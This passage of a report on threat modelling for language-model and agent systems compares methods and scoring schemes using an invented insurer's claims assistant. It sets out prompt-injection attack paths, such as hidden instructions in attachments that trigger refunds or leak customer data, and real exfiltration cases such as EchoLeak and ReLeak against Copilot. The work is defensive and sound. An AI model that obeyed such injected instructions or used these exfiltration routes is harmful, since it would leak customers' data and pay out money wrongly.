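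2. The user draws the architecture with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up matching threats in catalogues from ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), OWASP and MITRE.
5. The user decides which suggestions apply.
6. The tool suggests controls.
7. If the organisation wants a risk analysis, experts estimate the possible losses.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on the design of a healthcare data platform. Four experts had already identified 44 threats in the design, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's catalogue. Seven people without security knowledge then used the tool, and the experts judged that four of them, including a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat. The paper's summary, that "participants effectively identified all potential threats", overstates a result of four out of seven. A participant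 could also have found every relevant threat by accepting all 96 suggestions. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats each participant kept, so readers can't rule this out.

von der Assen and colleagues also describe a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. Because an adviser would check each letter, the firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern. The tool extracted ten assets, and filtering by confidentiality left four. For customer data it suggested six threats, and the architect kept the three that could occur while the system was running. All three concerned leaks. Prompt injection was not among them, although the system would take in case files from a third party.

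This choice was defensible for a firm that reads every letter before sending it. The invented insurer's assistant sends replies and pays refunds without anyone checking them, so the same filter would hide its most serious threats. An assessor who uses an asset-centred tool should run it again with integrity as the main concern and compare the two lists of threats.

### Using the ATLAS and OWASP catalogues

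A catalogue of known attacks helps the team find threats it has never heard of. MITRE ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a much shorter list of risks, compiled by security practitioners. For each entry, the assessor checks whether the diagram contains what the attack needs. If it does, the assessor writes a threat record for that part of the diagram. Otherwise, the assessor notes in a line why the entry does not apply.

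ATLAS and the OWASP list overlap but are not interchangeable. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared them as they stood in October 2024 and found an ATLAS equivalent for seven of OWASP's ten entries. They found none for insecure output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checks), excessive agency or overreliance. All three concern what happens after the model produces its output. This gap in ATLAS is serious for the claims assistant, because its output can trigger payments.

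Catalogues also change between editions. The OWASP list that Nagaraja and Bahsi used had entries for insecure plugin design, overreliance and model theft. The 2025 list has no entries under those names but includes system prompt leakage, misinformation, and weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to retrieve documents. Two suppliers could truthfully claim to have covered "the OWASP top ten" after checking different things, so the assessor should record which edition each supplier used.

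In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications, in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Its entries include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and poisoning of memory and context. The poisoning entry applies to the insurer's newly discovered memory.

### Three methods on one company's e-mail system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried out three methods on the small company's system for e-mails and market reports, described earlier. A literature search in June 2025 had given them 337 papers, of which eight described suitable methods based on a system's architecture. They chose three designed for generative AI:

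- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts assets into groups such as data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and remedies for each group.
- ADMIn, short for "Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input", works through predefined attacks on those three targets.
- ThreatFinderAI works as described above.

The researchers applied the methods themselves. They examined only the four of the system's 10 processes that involve generative AI, and the 11 flows into and out of those four. Elsewhere they count only three model-supported processes. They then matched the threats each method found to OWASP's categories. The table shows how many processes and flows each method flagged.

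| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| 3. Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| 5. Improper output handling | None | None | None |
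| 6. Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| 7. System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | None | None | None |
| 10. Unbounded consumption (exhausting computing resources) | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

Of the nine applicable categories, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. Using all three methods together would still have covered only four, because they all missed the same five.

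The supply-chain gap is striking for a system that depends on Microsoft's workflow software and a hosted model. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, none of the methods has symbols or threat lists for components such as third-party machine-learning libraries or container images (packaged copies of software). Three of the other gaps, improper output handling, excessive agency and misinformation, again concern what happens to the model's output. Missing these threats may lead to a bad report in a system that writes market reports, or to an unapproved refund at the invented insurer.

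The entry for prompt injection under the AI-as-a-Service framework is blank partly because of labelling. The framework includes evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. This is close to prompt injection, but the researchers assigned a category only where the match was clear. A developer using the framework might still have missed prompt injection, because the word "evasion" suggests altering a stop sign to fool an image classifier more than putting an instruction in a PDF.

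A filled cell shows that a method raised a threat of that kind, not that an attack would have worked. The researchers do not report how many threats were wrong or trivial. ThreatFinderAI may also have had an advantage, because it draws on an OWASP catalogue and the methods were assessed against a different OWASP list.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on a six-point scale in seven areas. ThreatFinderAI scored highest in every area, including identifying AI-specific threats and the effort required for regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on finding threats relevant to the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that this is because one of ADMIn's three targets is the model, and the company does not develop its own models. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve people's behaviour.

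The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One wrote about data leaking through cloud interfaces, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They wanted any method they adopted to come with checklists or templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their ticketing system.

These ratings are weak evidence of how the methods perform in use, because the developers never used them and could only guess at the effort involved. They read a report that described each method, its findings and its coverage of the OWASP list, so they already knew that ThreatFinderAI had done well. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge that the survey captures first impressions, that one case cannot represent other systems, and that their own interpretation may have influenced the matching. The pattern of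 gaps is more informative than the ranking, because all three methods share it and the missing categories resemble those that Nagaraja and Bahsi could not find in ATLAS.

### Layers and unsafe actions

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to show where flawed output can spread, who is responsible for checking it, and where over-reliance becomes dangerous. Two methods outside their comparison partly cover the gaps.

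MAESTRO is a method for finding threats in systems of AI agents. Ken Huang published it in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, which includes the users and other agents around the system. The analyst lists the threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that cross between layers.

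For the claims assistant, the layers help the assessor ask useful questions about parts that carry little traffic, such as the monitoring software and the machine that runs the orchestrator. If an old e-mail in the store of past claims leads to a refund, the threat crosses layers, from data operations to the agent framework. But the insurer has only one agent, so threats from agents impersonating or misleading each other do not apply. Layers also make it harder to see which arrow needs a control, so the assessor must map each finding back to the diagram.

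System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it. Its users treat an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. They first decide which losses to prevent. Next, they draw who or what controls each process, including the feedback each controller receives. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and finally work out what could cause them. For a refund, an analyst would consider four kinds of unsafe action:

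- The assistant does not pay when it should. A policyholder has a valid claim, but a faulty import has given her policy the wrong expiry date.
- It pays when it should not. An invoice contains hidden instructions, or a clerk has already settled the claim.
- It pays at the wrong moment, before the orchestrator has read the policy record.
- It continues for too long. Automatic refunds go on after the policy database has failed.

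Only the hidden instructions involve an attacker. Looking for causes also exposes missing feedback. In the insurer's table of flows, the payment service confirms to the action handler that each refund went through, but no flow reports that a refund was wrongful. The assistant could therefore repeat the same mistake every day without any part of the system detecting it.

STPA deals directly with excessive agency, since the analyst has to ask when each action would be unsafe. It also covers the wrong letter about a late claim, if the team includes a policyholder's loss among the losses it wants to prevent. It is less useful for finding how an attacker would get in, and analysing every action of a large system takes a lot of work. The case for both methods rests on how well they fit the problem. The comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cannot show whether either would have found more in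 practice.

### Automated threat modelling

Checking 111 pairings by hand is tedious, and developers have built tools that use language models to do it. Judging such a tool requires knowing what reference its developers measured it against, because a tool can easily generate a long, plausible list of threats that may still omit the important ones.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an "A" to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. Three image-reading models examine a diagram, and another language model merges their findings into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with matching lists of threats and mitigations. They set aside one-sixth of the records for testing but report no accuracy figure on that test set.

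The ASTRIDE paper does report how the models' error changed during training. For the model it plots, the error on held-back data was up to three times the error on the training data, which the paper describes as a sign of overfitting. It also gives before-and-after examples. In one, a model flagged one threat before training and three afterwards. That may be an improvement, but nobody checked the threats against an independent expert's list. The paper therefore has no measurement to support its claim that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". Even a high score on the test records would mainly have shown that the models could reproduce machine-made labels.

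Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues took measurements in *PriMod4AI* (2026), and were more careful about what they could compare them with. Their tool looks for privacy threats using LINDDUN, a seven-category privacy counterpart to STRIDE, and a collection of attacks on trained models, such as membership inference. For each data flow, it retrieves the seven most relevant passages from this material and prompts a language model to identify threats. They tested it on a face-recognition login system with seven data flows and a self-driving system with 14.

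Savaliya and colleagues compared PriMod4AI's results for the LINDDUN categories with those of PILLAR, another tool based on a language model, after a human analyst had removed PILLAR's irrelevant suggestions. PriMod4AI reproduced between 77.5% and 85.2% of PILLAR's pairings of flows with categories. Savaliya and colleagues say that PILLAR is not a standard of correctness. The two similar tools often named the same categories, but both could have missed the same threat.

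For the full set of threats, Savaliya and colleagues compared two language models running inside PriMod4AI. The models agreed on 78% of judgements for the login system and 72% for the self-driving system. The researchers read the login result as a sign of "largely non-hallucinatory reasoning", but agreement does not show this, because both models received the same instructions and drew on the same reference material, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

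The researchers also counted agreement in a way that inflates it. They treated two threat names as the same if more than a fifth of the distinct words in the two names combined were shared. By this rule, "data poisoning" and "data leakage" are one threat, because they share one word out of three. The paper's Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75 for the login system also looks wrong. If two raters make yes-or-no judgements and agree 78% of the time, kappa cannot exceed about 0.58. Averaging over separate flows might explain the higher value, but the paper does not mention it.

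Savaliya and colleagues list the lack of an expert-checked reference as a limitation. Their results support the claim that the tool produces fairly repeatable output, but not the stronger claim that such methods "significantly enhance the rigor, coverage, and reproducibility" of privacy threat modelling.

A system with known flaws would be a better reference. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses two deliberately vulnerable applications to compare Microsoft's threat-modelling tool with ThreMoLIA, a tool based on a language model. It measures coverage, which is how many of the known weaknesses each threat model includes. It leaves precision, which would show how many of ThreMoLIA's suggestions are wrong, to a later paper. An assessor needs to know precision as well, because someone has to read every false alarm.

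Until such figures exist, it makes sense for the team to make its own list of threats before using an automated tool. The team can then check each threat the tool adds against the diagram. If the tool runs first, people may edit its list without looking for what it left out, and a short list is not evidence that the system is safe.

### Matching the method to the system

STRIDE and the current OWASP list for language models are probably enough for an application in which a model only drafts text for a person to check. Most of the remaining threats concern who can read the data and whether the person checks the drafts.

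An organisation that collects training data or trains its own models benefits more from an asset-centred method and from ATLAS, because much of what it needs to protect exists before the system goes live. MAESTRO is worth the extra work when several agents exchange messages or share tools. If a system handles sensitive personal data, the assessor should add LINDDUN, since Nagaraja and Bahsi caution that their STRIDE analysis does not cover all privacy concerns, such as whether someone can link records to a person.

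STPA suits systems that act without approval or give answers people rely on. It can be applied to only part of a system. The invented insurer could apply STRIDE to every element, starting with the flows that carry strangers' text, then check the two OWASP lists, and use STPA only for paying a refund, sending a reply and rejecting a claim.

The supply chain needs separate treatment, because none of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested identified threats from it. The insurer can go through its component inventory and ask what would happen if each supplier's product stopped working, changed without notice or arrived with malicious code in it. The inventory should include the software that extracts text from PDFs, which handles every invoice but has no shape of its own on the diagram because it is part of input assembly.

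## Tracing attack paths and ranking them

Joining the listed threats into attack paths shows the team which ones combine into a loss, how far each weakness gets an attacker, and where one control would stop the whole sequence. In the invented example, three entries on the insurer's list look modest on their own but together let a stranger take €500 repeatedly: the PDF software passes on hidden text, the payment service does not compare refund orders with open claims, and refunds have no daily limit.

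Some reviews still score threats one at a time. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), for instance, rates each threat to language-model systems on two general security scales. Scoring threats separately is quicker, but a weakness that gives an attacker no further access can get the same score as one that leads to the payment service.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. The steps join in three ways:

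- With OR, any one of the steps is enough.
- With AND, the attacker needs all of them, in any order.
- With an ordered AND (or "sequential AND"), the attacker needs all of them in a fixed order.

Each defence hangs from the step that it makes harder. Part of the tree for a wrongful refund at the fictional insurer looks like this:

- Goal: get a refund that the insurer does not owe (ordered AND)
  1. Put instructions in front of the model (OR): in a new attachment, in an old e-mail among the past claims, or in the memory
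  2. Get the model's output to request a refund
  3. Get the payment through (AND): the amount is no more than €500, and nothing compares the order with an open claim

A check in step 3 works whichever entrance the attacker used, whereas a defence against hidden text in new attachments covers only one of the three entrances in step 1.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, build such trees for the healthcare assistant they had earlier analysed with STRIDE, using the threats from that analysis as the steps. Each of the three trees covers one goal an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, or cutting off access to those records. The trees have 15 main branches in total.

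Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, execution and impact. A precondition is something that must already have gone wrong, such as the theft of a doctor's login. Execution is the attack that the precondition makes possible, such as a prompt injection. This division helps in choosing controls, because some make the system harder to reach, some make it harder to exploit once reached, and some limit the damage.

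### Scoring a path

To compare paths, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the CVSS score measures exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|
| AV, attack vector: how close the attacker must be | Network (N) 0.85; adjacent network (A) 0.62; local (L) 0.55; physical (P) 0.20 |
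| AC, attack complexity: whether success needs special conditions | Low (L) 0.77; high (H) 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required beforehand | None (N) 0.85; low (L) 0.62; high (H) 0.27 |
| UI, whether a legitimate user must do something | None (N) 0.85; required (R) 0.62 |

The weights for privileges apply when an attack stays within one security domain, which the paper assumes throughout. A flaw rated (N, L, L, N) can be exploited over a network, has low complexity, and requires an ordinary user's account but no help from anyone else. It scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.8. Raising the complexity to high gives (N, H, L, N), which scores 1.6. The highest possible score is 3.89, for (N, L, N, N).

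The number 8.22 has no meaning of its own. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain that mathematicians fitted the CVSS equation to experts' severity labels, and that the specification gives no reason for its constants. They then compared the equation's scores for 66 common kinds of flaw with the judgements of 12 of the maintainers' own experts, and found an average gap of only 0.13 points. So the equation represents its maintainers' opinions of single flaws well, but the comparison did not cover attack paths.

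At the design stage there is no real flaw to rate, so for each step Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and copy its four ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the most exploitable. If none fits, they adapt the ratings of an analogous flaw and record their reasoning.

They then combine the steps' scores. An OR takes the highest score among its alternatives, because an attacker can choose the easiest. An AND takes the lowest, because the hardest step decides whether the attack succeeds. For an ordered AND, they first set the execution step's complexity to low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and to high otherwise, including in a tie. The result is the lower of the precondition and execution scores.

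Impact counts only once, at the goal. Counting it at every step would inflate the score of a long path, and a single step, such as a stolen login, can lead to either a leaked record or dangerous medical advice. Impact equals 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss counts as 0.56. For each goal, the paper rates one of the three as high and the others as zero, which gives an impact of 3.60. The base score is the sum of impact and path exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

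For prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures, the tree has five alternative preconditions: a hijacked login, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key and an intercepted connection. The easiest, a hijacked computer, scores 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection's complexity stays low and it also scores 3.89. The path has an exploitability of 3.89 and a base score of 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale.

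### Results for the healthcare assistant

Before any controls are applied, 13 of the 15 branches have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session (5.9), under the first goal, and flooding the model with prompts (6.5), under the third.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then rescore two of the paths, both for the first goal (interfering with medical procedures), under four hardening scenarios. They give no scenario scores for the other two goals. The costs in the table are levels from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

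| Scenario | Prompt injection: exploitability, base score, cost | Orchestration errors: exploitability, base score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.89, 7.5, none | 3.89, 7.5, none |
| Harden the main preconditions | 2.84, 6.5, level 3 | 2.84, 6.5, levels 2–4 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62, 5.3, levels 2–3 | 1.62, 5.3, levels 3–4 |
| Harden execution only | 2.22, 5.9, levels 1–3 | 1.62, 5.3, levels 2–4 |
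| Harden both | 1.62, 5.3, levels 2–4 | 1.62, 5.3, levels 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first scenario protects only against a hijacked computer. An attacker can still hijack a login or misuse an account, so the score falls only to 2.84. Hardening all five preconditions works better than protecting the injection step alone. For orchestration errors, protecting execution gives the same score as hardening every precondition.

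The costs are harder to use because the paper reports the range of cost levels within a scenario and never adds up the costs of the controls. As a result, hardening all the preconditions for prompt injection appears to cost the same as hardening one, or less, although it includes that one control and several others. To compare the benefit per unit of cost, which was one of the paper's research questions, a team would first have to replace the levels with its own estimates in days or money.

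The advice to harden preconditions also does not apply to every kind of prompt injection. All five preconditions involve misusing either a user's access to the assistant or the connection that carries the prompts. Someone who plants instructions in an outside knowledge base needs none of them, but the tree lists the same preconditions for this attack too. At the invented insurer, the only precondition is being able to send an e-mail, which the insurer cannot remove without closing the mailbox, so it has to put its controls further along the attack path.

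### Problems with the scoring rules

The majority rule for complexity gives the wrong result in one of the paper's illustrations. An attacker can get in by either of two low-complexity routes, and the execution step is rated (N, L, L, N), which scores 2.8. The developers then harden the first route. This leaves one high rating and one low, and the rule resolves the tie to high, so the execution step becomes (N, H, L, N), which scores 1.6. But the second route is unchanged, and an attacker would use it. If that route scores at least 2.8, the path's score has dropped by 43% even though the attack is no harder.

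Resolving ties to high complexity makes the system look safer, because high complexity means a harder attack and a lower score. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this rule conservative, but a cautious defender would resolve ties to low complexity.

The rule can make a system look worse after the team removes an attack route. In another example, the attacker has an easy route that scores 2.8 and a harder one that scores 1.6. After the adjustment for complexity, the execution step scores 2.1, so the path scores 2.1 and the paper's equations give a base score of 5.7. (The paper instead prints 0.56, which is the impact rating, and calls the vote "tie-free" although it is split one to one.) If the team removes the harder route, only a low-complexity route remains. The execution step then rises to about 3.7, the path to 2.8 and the base score to 6.4.

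A better method is to score each route separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and take the highest score. For the published scenarios, this gives the same scores as the majority rule, so those results stand. The majority rule's error would affect a team that hardened one of two entrances and reported the lower score to its managers.

Another problem with taking the lowest score along a path is that a second layer of defence doesn't change the score unless it is harder to get past than the first. Suppose a filter stops nine attacks in ten, and a clerk independently stops nine in ten of those that remain. One attack in 100 succeeds, compared with one in ten with the filter alone, but the score is the same. This is why adding human approval to the hardened preconditions leaves the prompt-injection score at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it helps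 teams avoid "double-paying" for controls, but a team that took the advice literally could remove a useful safeguard.

Human approval also gets little credit as a single control. The paper represents it as "user interaction required", which lowers exploitability by 27% whether the reviewer studies the whole case or clicks "approve" without reading. The paper deliberately gives no credit for logging and alerts because they reduce losses after an attack without making the attack harder.

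FIRST, which maintains CVSS, recommends another way to score a chain of flaws in its *User Guide* (2019). In its example, the first flaw lets a remote attacker run code if a user does something, and the second gives a local user full control. The guide combines the exploitability of the first flaw with the impact of the second, because the first provides the local access that the second requires. This gives the chain a score of 8.8, while using the lower exploitability would give 7.8. The guide's method ignores any difficulty left in the second step, whereas the paper's method can count an obstacle that the attacker has already overcome. An assessor who publishes a path score should state which method produced it.

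### Whether CVSS can tell these attacks apart

CVSS may be too coarse for attacks on language models, no matter how the assessor combines the scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. The scores varied little from one attack to another, and factors with a fixed set of context-specific ratings, like those in CVSS, were particularly poor at distinguishing between attacks.

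This evidence has limits. Three language models rated the attacks, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning. Averaging can itself reduce variation. The models' CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven of nine known software flaws, but there was no independent measure of how severe the 56 attacks were, so some of the similarity in their ratings could reflect real similarity in severity.

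Nagaraja and Bahsi cite this finding and reply that CVSS can make meaningful distinctions once individual threats form part of a path, but their own baseline results don't support this. With an impact of 3.60 and a maximum exploitability of 3.89, the highest possible score for a branch is 7.5, and 13 of the 15 branches have that score. The OR rule makes this likely because one easy alternative is enough to give a branch the maximum score, and a more detailed tree has more alternatives.

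They acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their decisions to model attacks that come over a network and to give every goal the same high impact rating. They think the useful results are how much the score changes when a team adds controls and where the weak steps are in the tree. This second argument is a better defence than the first, because the hardened paths do have different scores, from 5.3 to 6.5, and two branches that both score 7.5 can need completely different repairs. But a manager can't use the baseline scores to decide which of the 13 branches to fix first.

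CVSS also leaves out much of what a ranking needs. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST warns against using it alone to assess risk. Exploitability describes the effort an attack takes. Nagaraja and Bahsi use it to estimate likelihood, but an easy attack will seldom happen if nobody has a reason to attempt it.

### Microsoft's case for putting impact first

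In another study of the healthcare assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) argues that this traditional method fails for systems used on a massive scale. Microsoft would prioritize risks by impact, so that a severe risk gets attention however rare it is, and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare failures may be handled through manual escalation and human review, while frequent ones need automated controls.

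Scale is the main reason to take rare failures seriously. At a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses happens 1,000 times a day.

The mistake, however, is measuring likelihood per use. If the team counts failures per day instead, multiplication works, because 1,000 failures a day times the harm of each gives the expected daily harm. The argument from scale also applies much less to the claims assistant, which would have such a failure only about once every hundred days.

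Microsoft's other argument applies at any scale. Multiplying a large impact by a small likelihood can create "false comfort", and people may then dismiss a severe risk as unlikely. This is a good reason for caution with a new AI system, because there is little experience to use in estimating rare events. The result is also an average, which doesn't describe a loss that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of medical records.

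Ranking by impact first can be expensive for a team with a fixed budget. Suppose the insurer's developers have 30 days for security work. One failure would cost €2 million, but they expect it only once in 400 years, and preventing it would take all 30 days. Three common failures each cost €20,000 a year and take ten days to fix. Preventing the €2 million failure first saves an expected €5,000 a year and leaves losses of €60,000 a year untreated.

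The choice depends on how much the team trusts the estimate of "once in 400 years". If the true figure is once in 33 years, the two options save the same amount. An error that large is quite possible for a system that has been running for a few months. The insurer might also reasonably pay extra to avoid a loss it could not survive.

Microsoft's distinction between priority and response eases the dilemma. The developers could spend two days on a procedure for switching off the affected tool and calling in a clerk, then use the other 28 days on the three common failures. They would finish two of them and most of the third. But Microsoft does not explain how to divide a budget or choose between two severe risks. Its rule that every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions should count as high-risk by default is also little help in ranking, because 14 of the claims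 assistant's 19 flows carry content that a stranger could have shaped.

### Two paths through the claims assistant

Both of the invented paths below begin with a stranger who hides instructions in an attachment. One ends in wrongful refunds, and the other ends with the assistant sending the stranger details of other customers' claims. The disclosure path gets a high complexity rating because the output filter looks for bank and health details in replies. The insurer estimates that a large leak would cost it €1 million.

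| | Refund path | Disclosure path |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest step | (N, L, N, N) | (N, H, N, N) |
| Path exploitability | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Base score | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Largest loss in a day, with no limit on total refunds | €5 million at 10,000 e-mails | €1 million |
| Largest loss in a day, with refunds limited to €5,000 in total | €5,000 | €1 million |

With no daily limit, both methods rank the refund path first. If the head of claims payments introduces a limit of €5,000 a day, the disclosure path comes first by impact. The refund path still scores 7.5 and stays first in the other ranking, because the limit doesn't make any single refund harder to obtain and Nagaraja and Bahsi hold impact fixed when they compare controls.

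Ranking by impact works better here. The limit has removed most of the danger from the refund path, but the path score cannot reflect this. The leak could expose details of customers' injuries and illnesses, which the insurer could not get back. The refund path still needs some attention, because a fraudster who reached the limit every day for 30 days would take €150,000. An alert whenever refunds reach the limit would help the insurer stop the fraud sooner, though it would not change the path score either.

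The trees are more useful than the scores for deciding where to put the remaining controls. Both paths pass through input assembly, so removing hidden text there would obstruct both. The refund path's score would fall to 2.22, but the disclosure path's score would stay at 2.22 because it already has the higher of the two complexity ratings. An attacker could still write the instructions in visible text, since nobody reads most of the e-mails before the model processes them. This control is worth having, but the insurer should not depend on it.

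Controls near the end of each path are more dependable. If the orchestrator could retrieve only the claims of the customer who is writing, past claims would not bring other customers' details into the prompt, and the model could not put them in a reply. The insurer would first have to confirm the customer's identity, because anyone can type somebody else's name in an e-mail. The assistant would also no longer be able to compare a new claim with similar ones, so the claims manager should agree to the change. On the refund path, the insurer could have the payment service match orders to open claims, as suggested earlier. An attacker would then need a policy and a claim of their own, which raises the privileges required from none to low and reduces the base score to 6.5.

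It makes sense for the insurer to set the daily limit and its alert first, because they take little work and reduce the largest loss. It can then add the restriction on past claims and the check at the payment service, and after that the removal of hidden text.

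## Risks that architecture review finds and model testing misses

The controls that the hypothetical insurer chose from its attack trees do not change the language model, so the model's test score would stay the same. However, they would reduce the insurer's maximum daily refund losses from €5 million to €5,000.

Some faults lie in permissions, connections and ordinary software, and no test of the model alone can detect them, because the model behaves the same way whether or not the fault exists. This is nearly true by definition, and many real cases illustrate it. It is less clear whether architecture review catches more of the serious risks in practice than model testing does. Showing that it does would require evidence of what reviewers found before anyone attacked, and there is very little.

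### One injection rate, two architectures

Suppose testers find that hidden instructions succeed against the claims assistant's model in 2% of attempts. Suppose also that an attacker sends 100 e-mails containing such instructions, which is 1% of what the insurer receives in a day. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. On average, two would succeed.

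The test report gives 2% whether the assistant only drafts replies or can also use its tools, but the harm differs. If it only drafts replies, the insurer gets two bad drafts, which a clerk will probably correct. If it can use its tools, the attacker gets either two refunds of up to €500 each or two e-mails about other customers' claims, and the insurer cannot take those e-mails back.

Fixing this through the model alone would be hard. To bring the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds below 1%, the developers would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%, a 200-fold reduction. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test attempts with no successes, and a real attacker would not keep to the testers' wording. A payment service that checks each order against an open claim and the policyholder's account blocks a refund to a stranger however often injections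 succeed.

The version that only drafts replies can still leak data outside the company before the clerk reads the draft, if the clerk's screen automatically loads images from web addresses in it. Researchers used this kind of path against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Excessive permissions

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services, including AI agents that act for employees. AppOmni, a security company, found that an outsider could run those agents with any user's rights. The attack combined a secret that was identical across the platform with a rule that linked accounts by e-mail address, and it bypassed multi-factor login. AppOmni, describing its own discovery, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges.

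A model test would not have found the fault, because the requests appeared to come from someone entitled to make them, so carrying them out was the correct response. An architecture diagram shows the fault at the arrow from the outside world to the agents' interface, if the arrow's label states how callers prove who they are.

Insiders can also have overly broad permissions. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed only one edit permission on Google's AI platform to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. An architecture diagram might accurately label that permission "can edit one agent", but the label would be badly misleading because it omits the risk to the other agents.

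In an experiment summarised in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), more than 75% of malicious commands ran successfully when nothing confined an agent that could run commands on a computer. A container (an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine) blocked nearly all of them. The container restricts the agent's permissions but does not make the model better at recognising malicious commands, so a test of the model would miss the entire improvement. According to the survey, confining agents this way without making them worse at their work is still an open problem.

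### Paths by which data can leave

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal some of that data with a single e-mail. Copilot had no tool for sending e-mail on its own, so an assessor who only listed its tools might have concluded that it could not send data out.

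The path went through four components. An outsider's e-mail entered the company and became part of Copilot's prompt, together with internal documents. The model's answer contained an image URL with internal data encoded in it, and the employee's program fetched the image automatically. A browser rule allowed requests only to approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

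Model testing could have exposed part of this problem. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions missed instructions written like an ordinary business request, which testers could have discovered by trying enough wordings. But testing the model could not have shown that its answer would cause another program to contact the internet. An architecture diagram can show this with an arrow from the Teams service to the internet, though many people would leave that arrow off a diagram of Copilot because Teams is a different product.

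Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differed even though both sets of experts could see the whole attack path.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that in 2026 Cato AI Labs found three more leaks of this kind, which it named ReLeak. One again used Teams, another used a background service that inspects files saved to Microsoft's cloud storage and visits the links in them, and the third used Copilot's code interpreter. TechRadar says Microsoft introduced the browser rule after EchoLeak, whereas Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as already bypassing it. In either case, the rule restricts only the browser,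 and other services can make requests too. Reviewers of any product can therefore usefully ask which of its components will fetch an outside address that appears in text.

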